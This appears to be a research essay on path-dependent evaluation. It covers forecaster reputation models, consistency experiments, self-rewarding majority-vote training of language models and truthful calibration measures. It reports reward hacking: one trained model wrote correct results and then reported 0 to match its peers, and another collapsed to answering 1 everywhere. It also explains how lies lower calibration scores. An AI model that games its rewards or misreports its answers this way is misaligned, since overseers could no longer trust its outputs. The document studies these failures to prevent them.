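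The evaluator sees only reports, though, and anyone can make three reports agree. Under a rule that demands three correct reports, both kinds of forecaster will report their first reading and repeat it twice. The rule then tests nothing but the first reading:

| Rule | Good forecasters hired (%) | Bad forecasters hired (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three readings right, if the evaluator could see them | 72.9 | 21.6 | 51.3 |
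| All three reports right | 90.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| One prediction after the third reading | 97.2 | 64.8 | 32.4 |
| Predict after the second reading, or wait and face worse odds | 94.5 | 60.0 | 34.5 |

Deb and colleagues proved that, among rules that always give a definite yes or no, none does better than scoring a single prediction at the right date and ignoring the others. The proof depends on there being only two possible results. If some series of reports earned the job whatever the result, every forecaster would submit it and the evaluator would learn nothing. Any other series worth submitting earns the job under only one result, so submitting it is a bet on that result, and forecasters bet on whichever they think more likely. The best rule can ignore consistency because forecasters can fake it without penalty.

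The best date may come well before the last one:

| Readings before the prediction | Good forecasters right (%) | Bad forecasters right (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 64.8 | 32.4 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 68.3 | 30.9 |
| 7 | 99.7 | 71.0 | 28.7 |
| 25 | 100.0 | 84.6 | 15.4 |

Good forecasters soon know nearly everything, and after that only the bad ones improve. Deb and colleagues compare this to an exam with one hard true-or-false question, where students all guess if they have too little time and all get it right if they have too much.

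An evaluator can do better still by leaving some decisions to chance. In the three-period example, a forecaster who predicts after the second reading gets the job for certain if right, while one who waits for the third reading gets it with probability 5/6 if right. A forecaster whose first two readings agree has no reason to wait. If they conflict, predicting immediately gives a 50% chance of getting the job. Waiting gives a bad forecaster the same chance (0.6 × 5/6) but raises a good forecaster's chance to 75%. The rule rewards early accuracy, which good forecasters achieve more often. Deb and colleagues show that some randomised rule beats the best single prediction whenever the series of readings runs long enough past the best date.

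This improvement also depends on collecting the reports over time. If the forecaster reports everything after the last reading, even a randomised rule can do no better than a single final prediction. In the example, the difference falls back from 34.5 to 32.4 points.

With three possible results, a definite rule can use more than one report. In another of Deb and colleagues' examples, a good forecaster's readings reveal only what will not happen, while a bad forecaster's are right half the time. The evaluator asks the forecaster to rule out one result after the first reading and to choose between the other two after the third. A good forecaster succeeds 87.5% of the time, the same as with a single final prediction. A bad one sometimes rules out the result that later readings favour, so its success rate falls from 56.3% to 53.1%.

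Monetary bets would change the problem even more. The evaluator could require applicants to accept a bet that pays 1 if their first prediction is right and costs 9 if it is wrong. On average, a good forecaster breaks even and a bad one loses 3. If the stakes are high enough, a bad forecaster's expected loss exceeds the value of the job, so only good forecasters apply.

### Choosing when to speak

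Forecasters often choose when to make a prediction. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst who is either an expert, who may learn the answer in any period, or a quack, who never learns anything. The analyst can make at most one prediction, at any time, and benefits in every period from a good reputation.

An expert who learns the answer early will say so only if waiting brings no advantage, so a correct early prediction has to lead to a better final reputation than a correct late one. But if predicting early were better in every respect, all quacks would guess at once. To keep some of them waiting, an expert who stays silent has to have a better reputation in the meantime than one who has made a prediction.

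Suppose experts and quacks are equally common, an expert has a 50% chance of learning the answer in each of two periods, and the benefit from reputation is the square of the odds that the analyst is an expert. Solving Smirnov and Starkov's equations for this case gives the following chances that the analyst is an expert, as the public sees them:

| Analyst's choice | After the first period (%) | After the result, if any prediction was right (%) |
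|---|---|---|
| Predict in the first period | 49 | 66 |
| Predict in the second period | 51 | 64 |
| Never predict | 51 | 56 |

Any prediction lowers the analyst's reputation at first, because quacks guess slightly more often than experts learn the answer. A wrong prediction reduces it to zero, since experts in this model never guess. A quack accepts that risk only because top reputations earn disproportionately more. If the benefit grew more slowly as reputation rose, quacks would not guess in both periods, and the model would generally allow only outcomes in which all analysts predict on the same date.

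*Persistence and Snap Decision Making* (Tajika, 2017) models an expert who gets two readings, the second better than the first. The expert can stay silent after the first reading but must make a recommendation in the end, and earns a reward if the final recommendation is correct. If the second reading is only slightly better, the model has an equilibrium in which the expert speaks at once, despite the reward for accuracy, and then repeats the recommendation whatever the second reading shows.

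The expert does this because evaluators are stricter about recommendations that rest on better information. Suppose the accuracy of an expert's first reading is equally likely to be 60% or 90%, and the second reading doubles the odds of being right. If the evaluator thinks the recommendation came from the first reading, the expert's estimated accuracy becomes 78% after a right answer and 66% after a wrong one. If the evaluator thinks it came from the second, the figures are about 77% and 65%, so the expert gets less credit for being right and is hurt more by being wrong. An expert who speaks early keeps the more lenient standard only by sticking to the first reading. A right to silence may therefore not prevent snap decisions, though this result doesn't show that experts will always make them.

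Silence improves an analyst's reputation in Smirnov and Starkov's model because a silent analyst may never have to guess. The expert in Tajika's model can postpone the test but not avoid it, and postponing it makes it harder.

### What people do in the laboratory

In *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), Falk and Zimmermann tested whether people treat consistency as a sign of ability. Participants looked at a text for a minute and estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in it, then did the same with a second text. They knew the count was the same in both texts (it was 233). Each estimate earned up to 5 euros, depending on its accuracy. In the main version, another participant, the principal, chose one of two people for a further task, seeing only how far apart each person's two estimates were. Being chosen was worth 10 euros.

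Three quarters of the principals chose the person with the smaller gap, and the estimators anticipated this. The average gap was 17.3 when a principal would see it and 53.8 in a control group without principals. In the control group, people with smaller gaps were also more accurate, so the gap was a sensible clue for principals to use, but in the main version it no longer predicted accuracy. Like the consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues devised for language-model forecasters, the gap was informative only when nobody was trying to do well on it.

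This is good evidence that people produce consistency when others reward it, but weaker evidence that they sacrifice accuracy to do so. The two texts had the same answer, so an honest estimator would also have used the first reading when making the second estimate. The principals could judge only by the gap, so the experiment can't show how much weight people give to consistency when they also know who was right. The later published version, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), likewise concludes that people value consistency as a sign of skill and therefore act consistently.

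A second experiment in the 2011 paper is more like revising a forecast. Participants estimated the number of peas in a bowl after receiving the average estimate of an earlier group, which was fairly accurate. Some had first written down their own estimate and shown it to the experimenter, while the others had only looked at the bowl. Those who had written an estimate gave final answers further from the earlier group's average, which cost them money. No one was going to hire them, so a wish to appear consistent to the experimenter, or to themselves, may have been enough to produce this effect. Writing down a number may also have made it easier to remember.

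*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) tested the simpler claim that concern for reputation makes people misreport. A reporter saw the outer colour of a ball, blue or orange, but not the colour of its core. The ball came from one of two urns. In the informative urn the two colours always matched, and in the other the outer colour was unrelated to the core's. The reporter announced an outer colour, an evaluator then saw the core, and the reporter's pay rose with the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. Reporters who saw blue had to say so, but those who saw orange could report either colour.

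When 80% of the cores were blue, theory predicted that reporters would always hide an orange ball, because orange was probably a sign of the uninformative urn, but they were truthful 37% of the time. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2018), an earlier version of the paper, emphasised this unexpected honesty. But when 60% of the cores were blue and honesty could be an equilibrium, reporters were truthful only 49% of the time, so the results don't show that people are generally more honest than the theory implies. About 30% of the reporters were mostly truthful in both conditions, perhaps because they disliked lying.

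The evaluators also departed from the theory. They reacted more strongly to whether a report of blue was accurate in the 80% condition, where reporters lied more and accuracy therefore revealed less about their ability. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with a program that treated every report as truthful, truthfulness in the 60% condition rose by 17 percentage points. The program gave accurate reports more weight, which gave reporters a stronger incentive to be honest.

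Each round involved one report, so this experiment can't show whether people defend earlier reports. But it casts doubt on a premise of the models above, that evaluators know how forecasters distort their reports and correct for it. The owner in Li's model learns to discount repetition, but a real owner might keep rewarding it.

### Reputation without a career

In the economic models, a career matters only because it makes pay depend on what a path suggests about ability. A language model in training has no future employer, but it could face the same incentive if a judge program gives higher rewards to answers that look dependable, or if a developer keeps whichever version of the model seems most confident. The economic models imply this, but the experiments above tested people, so they cannot confirm it for language models.

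Suppose a model answers a question, receives more evidence and answers again, and the judge cannot check either answer. When the model answered honestly, repeated answers were right 80% of the time and changed answers 60% of the time, so the judge gives a reward of 0.8 for repeating an answer and 0.6 for changing it. If the new evidence contradicts the model's first answer, changing it would be right 60% of the time and repeating it at most 40%, but repeating it still earns the higher reward. Training that credits the second answer with this reward will make the model repeat its first answer more often, regardless of the evidence.

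Tajika's expert persists whether or not it knows how able it is, so a model doesn't need that knowledge to do the same. A single model can also match both of Li's types, because it knows some subjects well and others badly. A developer who trains ten versions and keeps only the one with the best score rewards gambling much as a superstar's wage does, since a version that comes second gains no more than one that comes last.

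The premise that evaluators adjust is less likely to hold. A judge program that stays fixed during training will keep awarding 0.8 for repetition after repetition has stopped being informative. Retraining the judge on the model's new behaviour could correct this, but only if someone eventually finds out which answers were right.

Deb and colleagues' evaluator has one event to judge by and can only hire or not hire. A developer can often test a model on thousands of questions with known answers and give graded rewards, and so has less need to infer ability from a path. Their point about timing still applies, because if two models can solve every problem in an hour, a ten-minute limit may be the better test.

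Li's result about collecting two reports at the end is a warning to anyone who wants to learn from a model's first impressions. A model that reasons before it writes may have settled on its final answer before it states its "first" one, and can then make the two agree without penalty. For the first answer to be informative, an evaluator has to collect it before showing the model the later evidence.

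## Training language models to agree with themselves

A judge that rewards repeated answers relies on the fact that, before training, repeated answers were more often right. Some training methods use the same pattern without a judge or an answer key. They ask a language model the same question many times, treat its most common answer as correct, and reward the model for giving it.

More exactly, the program samples n answers a₁, …, a_n to one question. The label ŷ is whichever answer occurs most often, and each sample earns

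r(a_i) = 1 if a_i = ŷ, and 0 otherwise.

*TTRL* (2025), short for "test-time reinforcement learning", uses a *majority-vote reward* to train models on the same questions they will be tested on. If 20 of 32 samples give the answer 12, those 20 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, even if the true answer is 15. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) and also used it for ordinary training.

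### Other samples, older copies and earlier turns

A majority vote compares a model's answer with other answers from the current model. A developer could instead compare it with answers from a frozen older copy, or with what the model said earlier in the same conversation.

Rewarding agreement with earlier turns is path-dependent in the strict sense, and it favours repeating the first answer whatever new evidence shows, as the steady forecaster does. If training also credits the first answer with that reward, the model gains by starting with an answer that is easy to repeat. (Models can stop revising even without such a reward, as Kumar and colleagues found when they trained on two attempts.)

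With a frozen copy, the labels are fixed before training begins, and the trained model can't change them. This criterion is therefore not path-dependent, even though some of the labels are wrong.

Within a single round of training, the majority vote isn't path-dependent either. The model samples its answers independently, and reordering them wouldn't change any reward. But each round's rewards change the model, which then generates the answers counted in the next round, so each label depends on which answers won earlier rounds. The majority label determines which answer earns the reward, so its effect doesn't cancel out like that of the running average that training subtracts from rewards.

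### How a lead becomes a certainty

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2, and B is correct. With enough samples, A nearly always wins the vote. For simplicity, let each round of training double the odds of the rewarded answer:

| Rounds of training | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
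| 1 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.067 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The average reward is the probability of A, so it rises from 0.5 to almost 1 while accuracy falls from 0.3 to almost 0. If A were the correct answer, the rewards would be the same, but accuracy would rise from 0.5 to almost 1. A developer who saw only the rewards could not tell the two cases apart.

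Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the general proposition that training on the majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which would keep the probability below 1 if it were heavy enough. But Shafayat and colleagues weighted theirs at only 0.001. At that weight, raising the probability from 0.5 to 1 incurs a penalty of about 0.0007 and adds 0.5 to the average reward.

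The proposition describes the overall tendency of training, and individual votes can go against it. With three samples and ties settled at random, A wins the vote 56% of the time, B 28% and C 16%. With 32 samples, A wins about 90% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that for some questions the label may change if the model answers again.

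Taking more samples gives a better estimate of which answer the model prefers, but doesn't show whether that answer is right, because all the samples share the model's mistakes. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to such correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. Majority voting also discards information. If answers A, B and C get 16, 10 and 6 votes, B and C both earn nothing. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection and notes that the most common answer to a complex problem is often wrong.

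### Why accuracy often rises

The reward can still improve a model's overall accuracy if its most probable answers are usually right. For example, a model might be asked 100 questions. On 70 of them, the correct answer is the most probable, with probability 0.5. On the other 30, a wrong answer is more probable, and the correct one has probability 0.3. Average accuracy starts at 44%. If training without any supplied correct answers makes the model always give the answer that was initially most probable, accuracy rises to 70%.

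Most of this gain was already available, since taking the majority vote of the untrained model would also get about 70 questions right. Training lets the model reach that level with one answer per question instead of dozens. Zhang, Yao and colleagues' results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fit this account. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Model | Untrained, one answer | Untrained, vote of four | Trained on right answers | Trained on majority votes |
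|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 66.2 | 67.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 78.2 |

Training on majority votes worked about as well as training on right answers for all three models. Shafayat and colleagues got larger gains with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. At its best, training on majority votes roughly doubled the model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on. When the training problems came from MATH or old AIME competitions, the best result from majority votes matched the best from right answers.

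For each of the 30 questions on which the correct answer trailed, 16 samples taken before training would include the correct answer 99.7% of the time, so a person or program able to recognise it could pick it out. After training, the correct answer almost never appears. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to intervene before this happens by tracking the leading answer's share of the samples and how often the label has changed in recent rounds. These warning signs are useful and don't require knowing the correct answer, but they can't identify a wrong answer that had a large lead from the start.

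### One answer for every question

Shafayat and colleagues' third training set, DAPO, contains 17,398 mathematics problems, many of them hard. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 answers to each. Accuracy on the test problems at first rose as fast as in training on right answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps (6,400 to 9,600 problems), at about 75% of the accuracy that training on right answers eventually achieved. Accuracy then collapsed, just as the majority-vote reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model was answering every problem with a few incoherent words and the number 1.

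The collapse proposition doesn't predict this outcome. It treats each question separately, so it predicts that each will end with whichever answer was most likely at the start, and for very few problems would that have been 1. But a network uses the same parameters for all questions, so a habit learned on some of them can spread to the rest. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to everything earns the maximum reward. So does answering every question correctly, but that is much harder to learn on hard problems. The penalty for moving away from the original model was again too small to prevent this. Even if the original model had given the answer 1 only once in a million tries, making that answer certain would lower the reward by only about 0.014.

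A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH. The 7-billion-parameter model eventually collapsed on MATH too, after more than two passes through the problems.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several small models on majority votes and found one that gave wrong final answers after correct reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on 1,024 science questions, improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. They print two of its solutions from step 846. In one, asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, the model correctly multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole to get 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it correctly derived the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both solutions earned the full reward because all the other samples had also answered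 0.

This is an unusually clear example of strategic distortion because the model wrote the correct result a few lines above its false report. *AlphaBet* calls this a reporting gap. The reward depends only on final answers, so it gave the model no incentive to stop reasoning correctly. But two solutions are too few to show how often the reasoning stayed correct, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer.

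Of the models that Rahman and colleagues tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, another specialist, kept improving when trained with majority votes. The researchers also rewarded models for confidence, measured by how strongly a model favored each next word over the alternatives. That reward led to collapse in every setting.

### Paying for variety

One way to prevent collapse is to reward a model for keeping its answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong such a reward has to be. Their simplest case pays each answer the probability that another sample will agree with it, and adds a term of weight c that pulls the model towards giving all n answers equal probability. There are three regimes:

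- If c is below 1/n, the model almost always settles on the answer that led at the start.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it always ends up with all answers equally likely.
- In between, the result depends on how large the lead was.

With ten possible answers, the two boundaries are 0.1 and 0.278. If one answer leads and the other nine are equally likely, Hwang and Hwang's equations give these final probabilities for the leader:

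| Weight on variety, c | Leader starts at 20% | Leader starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 10% |

A weight of 0.2 prevents collapse if it is applied while the lead is small, but not once the leading answer has reached 30%. The boundaries also depend on the reward, so a weight that works for one form of agreement may fail for another. For the majority-vote reward with ten answers and 16 samples, the boundaries are 0.363 and 0.766.

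Developers more often add a bonus for rare answers. Suppose 15 of 16 samples agree and one differs. The one that differs misses the reward of 1. If the bonus is c times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the samples, that sample's bonus is c × log 15 larger than each of the others', so its total reward is higher once c exceeds 1/log 15, or about 0.37. This matches Hwang and Hwang's general threshold of 1/log(G − 1) for G samples. But GRPO, a popular training algorithm, divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which enlarges small disagreements. A bonus added after that division has to be two to three times as large.

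None of these terms can correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that a term that treats all answers alike keeps them in the same order, so an answer that starts second stays behind the leader. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse. It raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was right, but a single answer was right less often than after plain majority-vote training. The bonus therefore helps only if something else can later pick out the correct answer.

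### Changing who votes

Shafayat and colleagues tried three simpler fixes. One was to stop training when the model's performance peaked. They could find the peak by testing the model on 1% of the DAPO problems with known answers, because it came at nearly the same step on every test.

Another was to take all the labels from the original model before training started. This kept training stable and gave results comparable to those from continually updated votes. Fixed labels block the shortcut because they differ from problem to problem, so a model that always answers 1 would earn almost no reward. But they don't correct the original model's mistakes. In the example with 100 questions, the model would still learn 30 wrong answers.

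The third repair was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. Shafayat and colleagues chose these either by how often the original model was right or by how strongly its samples agreed, which requires no correct answers. Training did not collapse in three passes through the data with either method, and accuracy came close to that of training on the whole set with correct answers. The samples soon agreed about 90% of the time. Training has little further effect when all the samples for a problem receive the same reward, because the model learns from differences in reward between them.

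The same thing happens on very small sets of problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it soon settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, and accuracy stayed high. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, also found that training on small sets was safe, even when the model initially preferred a wrong answer to every problem.

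Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, changed the voters instead. In one version, a program rewords each question, and the majority answer to the reworded question becomes the label for the original, and the other way round. If the wording of a question led the model to a wrong answer, the other version may not repeat the mistake. In another version, the labels come from a "teacher", a copy of the model that is updated slowly:

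new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model.

At α = 1 the teacher is frozen, and at α = 0 it is simply the current model. If α stayed at 0.99, about 37% of the original teacher would remain after 100 steps. In practice Zhang, Zhu and colleagues let the teacher change quickly at first and then more and more slowly. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH problems, with these results on four mathematics tests:

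| Source of labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Right answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Vote on reworded question | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

The new methods beat the plain majority vote on three of the four tests and did slightly worse on AIME24, which has only 30 problems. The figures for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, probably overstate how much the model learned. A model that solves 72% of competition problems should get more than 28% of school arithmetic right, so it was presumably failing to present its answers properly, a problem that almost any training would fix.

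Training was also more stable with these methods than with the older rewards, but neither method fully removes the shortcut. A model that answers 1 to every question also answers 1 to every reworded question, and a slow teacher would eventually do the same. The methods make the shortcut harder to find, because the model has to change its answers to both wordings or keep answering 1 until the teacher does too.

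He, Zuo and colleagues are pessimistic about such repairs. They argue that any reward a model derives from its own confidence, or from agreement among its own answers, strengthens preferences it already has. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell under every such reward they tried, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method. They count voting across reworded questions among these rewards. On tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one, they got more lasting improvement by having the model check its answers.

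If the starting model matters most, developers can improve it before using majority votes. Rahman and colleagues did this with Llama3.2-3B, which had failed in the earlier tests. They trained it further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. Majority-vote training then improved its accuracy, but not when they replaced the worked reasoning with final solutions alone. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which tries to explain when these rewards can replace an answer key, still describes the question as unsettled.

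### Rewarding a solution that never wavers

Zhang, Yao and colleagues proposed another remedy, CoVo, which does judge the path. At each point in a solution, it checks which of several candidate answers the model assigns the highest probability. *Consistency* is the share of these points at which the model's final answer is already the most likely. *Volatility* is how far into the solution a different answer was last the most likely.

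Before training, these measures separated correct from incorrect solutions very well. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, average consistency was 0.82 for correct solutions and 0.24 for incorrect ones, while volatility was 0.31 for correct solutions and 0.82 for incorrect ones. After training on a reward built from the two measures, with a bonus for exploration, the three models in the earlier table solved 51.2%, 68.2% and 78.4% of MATH-500, slightly more in each case than with majority votes. Zhang, Yao and colleagues report that the reward also stayed accurate for longer.

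Using the measure as a training target, though, rewards the model for settling on an answer early. Suppose a solution has ten checkpoints, and the model favours a wrong answer at the first six, then corrects a mistake and favours the right answer at the last four. Its consistency is 0.4 and its volatility is 0.5. The simpler version of the reward subtracts volatility from consistency, so this solution scores −0.1, while one that favours the same wrong answer throughout scores 1. Because the first checkpoint comes before any reasoning, a perfect score requires the model to favour its final answer from the question alone. The accuracy results show no sign that this did harm, but the experiments did not test whether the trained models had become less likely to correct themselves.

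### Ignoring what should not matter

Some developers want consistency for its own sake. A model that answers a plain question correctly may change its answer when the user adds "I think the answer is B", and a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when someone puts it in a fictional story. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to the altered prompt as it did to the plain one. One method used the model's response to the plain prompt as the target for the altered prompt, and another made the model's internal activity similar for both prompts. Both methods reduced the model's tendency to adopt users' opinions by about the same amount, but the first worked better against disguised requests.

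Giving the same answer to every prompt would not satisfy this criterion, because the targets come from the model's own responses to many different plain prompts. The model's accuracy on plain prompts limits what the training can achieve. If a model gets 80% of plain questions right and 60% when users suggest wrong answers, perfect consistency would raise the 60% only to 80%.

Someone also has to decide which additions to a prompt are irrelevant. If users who volunteer an answer are right 90% of the time, their opinion is good evidence, and a model that learns to ignore it will stay at 80% accuracy when it could have done better. The method is safest for additions that cannot change the right response, such as the fictional story around a dangerous request.

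### Coherent and wrong

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency in forecasts by how much a trader could earn from the contradictions. If a model gives two rival parties a 60% chance each of winning, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 0.60, where each bet pays 1 if that party wins. The trader collects 1.20 and, because at most one party can win, pays out no more than 1, keeping at least 0.20.

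A forecaster whose probabilities fit together is immune to such trades, but it can still be badly wrong. Suppose one of the two parties is certain to win. The table gives the total squared error of three pairs of forecasts, where lower is better:

| Forecasts for parties A and B | If A wins | If B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

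Replacing both forecasts of 0.6 with 0.5 removes the contradiction but lowers the error by only 0.02, whoever wins. Forecasts of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B are also coherent, but if B wins, their error is more than three times that of the contradictory pair. This helps explain why Paleka and colleagues could make a forecaster's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. The contradiction shows that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but we need evidence about the parties to find out which one and by how much.

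A model trained on such checks alone could therefore end up with any of many coherent sets of beliefs, most of them false. If the only check were that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the model could pass by answering 0.5 to everything. More checks rule out more of these shortcuts, but they can't rule out a consistent set of false beliefs, because none of them compares an answer with what happened.

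## Calibration scored over a sequence of forecasts

Unlike a consistency check, a test of *calibration* compares forecasts with outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if events forecast at a given probability happen about that often, so that it rains on about 70 of every 100 days with a 70% forecast. Foster and Hart (2021) point out in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that only a long series of days can prove a 70% forecast wrong. However, because the evaluator judges the whole series, a forecaster can make up for an error on one day with a false forecast on another.

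### Cancelling an old error

To calculate calibration error, the evaluator puts all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. If the forecaster said p on n(p) occasions and the event happened on k(p) of them, the group has an excess of

D(p) = k(p) − p·n(p).

The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, adds up the sizes of these excesses, ignoring their signs, and divides by the total number of forecasts T:

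ECE = (|D(p₁)| + |D(p₂)| + …)/T.

Suppose a forecaster honestly gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 flips of a fair coin, and 55 come up heads. The excess of 5 is normal chance variation for 100 flips. The forecaster then knows that the next ten events will not happen. Honest forecasts of 0% would all be correct, but they would leave the excess of 5 in the 50% group. If the forecaster says 50% on those ten events instead, the group contains 110 forecasts and 55 events that happened, which is exactly half.

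| Forecasts for the last ten events | Size of the 50% group | Excess in that group | ECE | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (honest) | 100 | 5 | 0.045 | 25 |
| 50% (false) | 110 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 |

Each false forecast reduces the excess by 0.5. After 45 heads, the forecaster would have needed events that were certain to happen. If the forecasts had been about rain, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 20% would have carried it on ten days that the forecaster knew would be dry.

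The squared error is the sum of two parts, one measuring calibration and the other measuring how much the outcomes vary within each group. The honest forecaster's total of 25 consists of 0.25 for calibration and 24.75 for variation. The false forecasts reduce the calibration part to 0 but raise the variation to 27.5, because they mix ten predictable events with a hundred unpredictable ones. An evaluator who looks only at calibration therefore rewards the false forecasts for the reduction of 0.25 and overlooks the increase of 2.75 in variation.

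This criterion is path-dependent because old and new errors multiply. If a group has an excess of D and the forecaster adds a forecast c for an event with outcome y, the squared excess changes by

(D + y − c)² − D² = 2D(y − c) + (y − c)².

When D is positive, the first term rewards the forecaster for a new forecast that is too high.

### How far existing measures are from truthful

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) began the systematic study of this problem in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*. They considered a forecaster who knows the probability of each event, given everything that has happened so far. A calibration measure is *truthful* if the forecaster gets the lowest expected error by reporting those probabilities. It is approximately truthful if the expected error from honest reporting is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest expected error any strategy can achieve, perhaps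 plus a small constant. All the existing calibration measures they examined were far from truthful.

One of their examples consists of blocks of three events: a coin flip, an event that is certain not to happen and an event that is certain to happen. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%, and the typical excess in the 50% group grows with the square root of the number of blocks. A dishonest forecaster says 50% on the coin and again on whichever certain event has the opposite outcome to the coin's. Each block then adds one event that happened and one that didn't to the 50% group, so the error is zero after every block.

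A forecaster can gain from lying even when no outcome is certain. Haghtalab and colleagues prove this for smooth calibration error, a common measure, whenever events are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Over T forecasts, an honest forecaster's total error grows at least as fast as √T, while another strategy keeps it to a power of log T.

ECE also rewards a lie that doesn't depend on past outcomes. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster almost never states the same probability twice, so each forecast forms its own group. A forecast of 0.4 then has an error of 0.6 if the event happens and 0.4 if it doesn't. Over 100 such events, honest forecasts have an average ECE of about 0.48, while forecasting 0.5 every time gives about 0.04.

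Evaluators often reduce this problem by grouping nearby forecasts, but forecasters still have an incentive to be vague. Hartline and colleagues show that under every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing each forecast with the average forecast never increases the error, whatever the outcomes.

A proper scoring rule applied to each forecast avoids both distortions, but it doesn't measure calibration separately. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of heads for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, yet their average squared error is 0.25, however many tosses there are. An evaluator can't tell from that figure whether the forecasts were badly calibrated or the events were hard to predict.

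### Counting a random half of the forecasts

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore designed a new measure, the *Subsampled Smooth Calibration Error* (SSCE). It builds on smooth calibration error, which uses weights instead of groups. The evaluator multiplies each forecast's error, y − p, by a weight f(p) between −1 and 1. The weights must change gradually with p, so forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 get nearly the same weight. Within that limit, the evaluator chooses the weights that maximize the total weighted error.

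The new step is to toss a fair coin for each forecast to decide whether it counts. SSCE is the average smooth calibration error over all the possible selections A:

SSCE = average over A of [largest total, over all allowed f, of f(p_t)(y_t − p_t) for t in A].

In the example with 55 heads, honest forecasts for the last ten events leave an excess of 5 in the full record. In a random half, the excess averages 2.5 but varies a good deal, and its average absolute value is about 2.9. With the ten false forecasts, the excess in a random half averages 0, but its average absolute value is still about 2.1 because it varies between selections. Lying therefore reduces the error by about 28% with subsampling, compared with 100% without it.

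The forecaster can balance the full record but not every random half of it. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's SSCE is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, whatever the events. That limits how much a forecaster can gain by lying, but this lie still lowers the SSCE from 2.9 to 2.1, so a forecaster who cared only about SSCE would tell it.

A low SSCE also guarantees little to people who act on the forecasts. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) looked for a measure whose low values would ensure that nobody who followed the forecasts did much worse than with the best single action repeated every time. They proved that no measure can provide this guarantee and be even approximately truthful if it also gives low errors to correct forecasts of fair coins. The conflict arises because a small change in a forecast can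 change a decision. A person may leave the umbrella at home when the forecast chance of rain is 49.9% and take it at 50.1%.

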